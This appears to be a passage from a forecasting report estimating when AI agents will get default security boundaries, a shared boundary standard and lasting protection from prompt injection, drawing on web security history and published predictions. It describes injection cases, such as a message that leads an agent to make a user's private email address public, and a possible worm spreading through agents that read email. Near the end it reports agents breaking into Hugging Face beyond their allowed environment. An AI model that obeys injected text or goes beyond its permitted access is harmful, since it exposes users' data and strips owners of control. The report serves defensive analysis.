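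The web cases show how large that error can be. None of the seven fixes had become the default 4.25 years after its attack was described. The rule would have given each a 54% chance of becoming the default in the next five years, so about four should have done so, but none did. The comparison is somewhat biased against the rule because long-running problems attract more attention from historians than quick repairs. Site Isolation, for example, became the default within a year of Spectre, but it isn't among the seven because Google had started the work earlier.

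For agents, the elapsed-time rule is therefore better as an optimistic starting point than as a forecast by itself.

### Three forecasts

The estimates below cover three separate outcomes. Each range contains the values we consider reasonable, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. The ranges aren't statistical confidence intervals.

| Outcome | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
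| Boundaries on by default in most leading agent products | 35–65% | 55–80% |
| A boundary standard shared across vendors | 5–15% | 35–50% |
| Prompt injection reduced to a minor cause of harm | 5–15% | 10–35% |

#### Boundaries on by default

For this outcome, more than half of the leading agentic browsers and more than half of the leading coding agents must have a boundary that works without user setup. The boundary must be enforced by software outside the model, and must limit which sites, files or network addresses the agent can use even if an attacker fools the model. Products that can only summarise pages don't count.

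Coding agents may already meet this test. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's Codex as running each task by default in a sandbox with no access to the computer's own files or the network. Anthropic's Claude Code starts in read-only mode and asks before writing anything. Agentic browsers are further behind. Chrome limits where its agent can act, but in early 2026 the agents in four of the seven products Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could read frames from other sites and type into pages.

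The lower end of the range comes from the web designs. The outcome requires several vendors to act, so Chrome's decision alone isn't enough. Six of the seven designs have been public for more than 3.5 years, roughly the age of the two-model pattern. None of the six became the default in a second major browser during the following two years, and only one, the removal of SHA-1, did so within five. From these counts, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/8 (12.5%) within two years and 2/8 (25%) within five. The upper end comes from the elapsed-time rule, which gives 32% and 54% for the same periods.

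Both then need adjusting for the differences between browsers and agents. Each adjustment multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 25% chance is odds of one to three. The multipliers are judgments, since nobody has measured them.

| Difference from the web cases | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Some major products already have boundaries | × 3 |
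| A few companies can update most agents, and websites don't have to do anything | × 2 |
| Boundaries interfere with useful tasks, and companies are competing to offer more capable agents | × 2/3 |
| Combined | × 4 |

The two-year lower estimate is a 12.5% chance, or odds of 1/7. Multiplying those odds by four gives 4/7, which is a 36% chance. The same calculation gives 65% for the two-year upper estimate, and 57% and 82% for five years.

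Some evidence suggests that security boundaries can be added without making agents much less useful. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* found no statistically significant loss in ordinary task performance after adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS. But commercial pressure discourages companies from waiting for such defences. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies were releasing these browsers because of competition, and that making them safe was "still an open question".

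#### A shared standard

Here at least two independent vendors must use the same published specification for a boundary around their agents. The specification could define, for example, how an agent labels text by source or which actions always need the user's approval, but a list of recommended precautions wouldn't count.

The web has six rough precedents. CSP went from a working design to a formal standard in about three years, and X-Frame-Options took about four. More than one browser supported SameSite within four years of its 2016 draft. Trusted Types took eight years to reach a second browser engine, and the local network restriction took 12. The same-origin policy had no standard for about 15 years.

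None of the six is known to have met the test within two years, and three met it within five. Laplace's rule therefore gives chances of 1/8 (12.5%) within two years and 4/8 (50%) within five. This report multiplies the odds by 1.5 because the small number of vendors should make agreement easier, then divides them by three because the lack of an agreed design to standardise should make it harder. Together, these adjustments halve the odds and lower the chances to 7% and 33%. The forecast ranges are therefore 7% to 12.5% within two years and 33% to 50% within five.

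The disagreement is partly about what a boundary should separate. *SPIDES* argues that the same-origin policy is the wrong main rule for browser agents. In one of its test cases, the agent reads a direct message on a social network with instructions to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile are on the same site, so a rule based on origins would allow this. The same rule would require approval when an agent carried harmless information between two sites at the user's request.

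Roesner and Kohlbrenner concluded that the way agentic browsers would fit with existing browser security was "not settled or standardized". WebMCP's draft addresses some of the same issues but isn't on the standards track. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists prompt injection among the main ways to attack agents. Agreement on the threats is useful, but vendors could still build incompatible defences.

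#### Prompt injection as a minor cause of harm

Prompt injection may already cause little harm because criminals have barely tried it. This outcome therefore requires that attackers use it at scale against agents that routinely handle email, payments and code, and that it still account for fewer than one in twenty serious agent security incidents reported publicly over a year.

Google's monitoring suggests that attackers are still at an early stage. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers found 32% more malicious injection attempts on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025, a pace that would roughly triple the number in a year. The attacks were mostly unsophisticated, and few used the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Current harm is therefore a poor measure of how well defences would hold up against a serious campaign.

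Three older attacks give a very rough base rate. OWASP dropped CSRF from its top-ten list 16 years after the attack was first described. SQL injection took about 22 years to become rare, by David C's dating, and XSS is still common after 26. Defences didn't succeed within the first decade in any of the three cases, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that they will for indirect prompt injection. That attack will be nearly nine years old at the end of 2031, so 20% is slightly too high for that date. Spreading the 20% evenly over the next five years gives 8% by the end of 2028.

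Anthropic's recent models are much harder to fool than earlier ones, which is a reason to raise these figures. But agents are also gaining authority, and some false claims are hard to check using only the information an agent has. This report treats these factors as roughly cancelling out. Halving and doubling the odds gives ranges of about 4–15% by the end of 2028 and 11–33% by the end of 2031.

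A default boundary doesn't guarantee this outcome. An agent confined to the electrician's website and the bank could still pay the wrong account.

### How sensitive are the estimates?

The estimate for boundaries uses the most data, so it can be tested in the most detail. The table shows the unrounded ranges that result from changing one choice at a time.

| Change | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
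|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 36–65% | 57–82% |
| Start the elapsed-time rule in February 2023, with Greshake and colleagues | 36–68% | 57–84% |
| Start it with Chrome's Auto Browse in January 2026 | 36–90% | 57–96% |
| Start it with Hardy's confused deputy in 1988 | 17–36% | 34–57% |
| Count Chrome's defaults alone | 57–65% | 71–82% |
| Leave out SHA-1 | 40–65% | 40–82% |
| Halve the combined adjustment | 22–48% | 40–70% |

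Moving the start from September 2022 to February 2023 changes little. Starting dates further from these matter a great deal and reveal a weakness in the rule. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) dates the launch of Auto Browse to January 28, 2026. Starting there puts the 90% upper estimate in 2028, only because so little time has passed. Sevilla and Erdil advise caution in exactly this situation, so that figure shouldn't carry much weight.

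Leaving out SHA-1 reduces the lower estimate for 2031 from 57% to 40%, because it was the only design to become the default in a second browser in time. Leaving out any one of the other five raises that estimate to 62%. The 23-year median from the earlier calculation is more stable. It stays between 19 and 23 years if any one of the seven cases is left out, and falls to 19 if Site Isolation is added at one year.

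All five finished cases use Chrome's dates, so they partly measure how one company makes decisions, which is a bigger problem than the number of cases suggests. Only two of those defences, SHA-1 removal and the local network restriction, are known to have become the default in a second major browser. If finishing requires that second browser, both took about 12 years from the description of the attack and the other five cases are unfinished, so the share still waiting never falls below 5/7, or 71%.

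The adjustments affect the estimates more than most of the dates do. If agents are only twice as favourable a case as browsers, instead of four times, the estimated chance of default boundaries by 2028 is 22–48%.

The other two forecasts are more fragile. The estimate for a shared standard depends on vendors starting work on a common draft soon. If they wait until 2029, they would have to move as fast as the quickest web precedent to finish by 2031. The estimate for harm is based on three attacks, and leaving out any one of them would raise its base rate from 20% to 25%, mostly because there is so little data.

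### Published predictions

No published prediction covers the same three outcomes, but several concern related questions. Some of the most optimistic were about jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. In 2024 Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of that year. *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, depended on at least three suitable experts agreeing by then that they had been. In December 2024, traders gave this a 4% chance. One commenter pointed out that a model that had resisted attacks also refused a harmless request to explain how to grow roses.

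Another Manifold question, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection in leading models whose weights anyone can download. It requires the kind of reliability people expect from Linux or Chrome, not perfection. In September 2025, traders put the chance at 22% by the start of 2026, 51% by the start of 2027 and 83% by the start of 2030. These odds are far more optimistic than this report's forecast for harm, even though a robust model is only one way to reduce harm. But the market deserves little weight, because it had just seven traders, who had bet a total of 116 units of play money.

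Researchers in the field were more cautious about the near term. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 people at a machine learning conference what worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. The most common answers were malicious code and stolen data. Jagielski remembered only one person mentioning defences and took this as a sign that the others did not expect a complete solution in 2025. No complete solution arrived that year. One participant, Yiming Zhang, guessed that total damage by the end of the year would be under $10 million, because people would not yet give agents enough access for attackers to do more.

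Willison predicted in January 2026 that developers would solve sandboxing within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*). Willison wanted to be able to run anyone's code on any device without risking the files on it. Codex's default sandbox is a step in that direction, but it covers only one company's agent. Willison also expected a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents, possibly a worm that spreads by prompt injection, but admitted making similar predictions every six months that hadn't come true. The Hugging Face break-in that July was a serious agent incident, but it didn't involve prompt injection.

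In August, Miessler (2026) also warned of more harm, suggesting in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the first major AI hack could spread through agents that read email. The scenario depends on openly available models matching GPT-6 or Fable 5 by late 2026 or early 2027, a condition that can soon be checked.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028, 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025. Gartner had earlier predicted that abuse of AI agents would cause a quarter of all company breaches by 2028 (Intelligent CXO, *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to*, 2024). Both predictions cover much more than prompt injection. But if injection caused even a fifth of that agent abuse, it would cause one in twenty company breaches, and it would be hard to call that a minor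 cause of harm by 2028.

Forecasters can also expect events too late. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. In July 2025, the median answer from 14 forecasters was July 2028, and their combined forecast gave only a 25% chance of it happening before the end of January 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two years before the median date.
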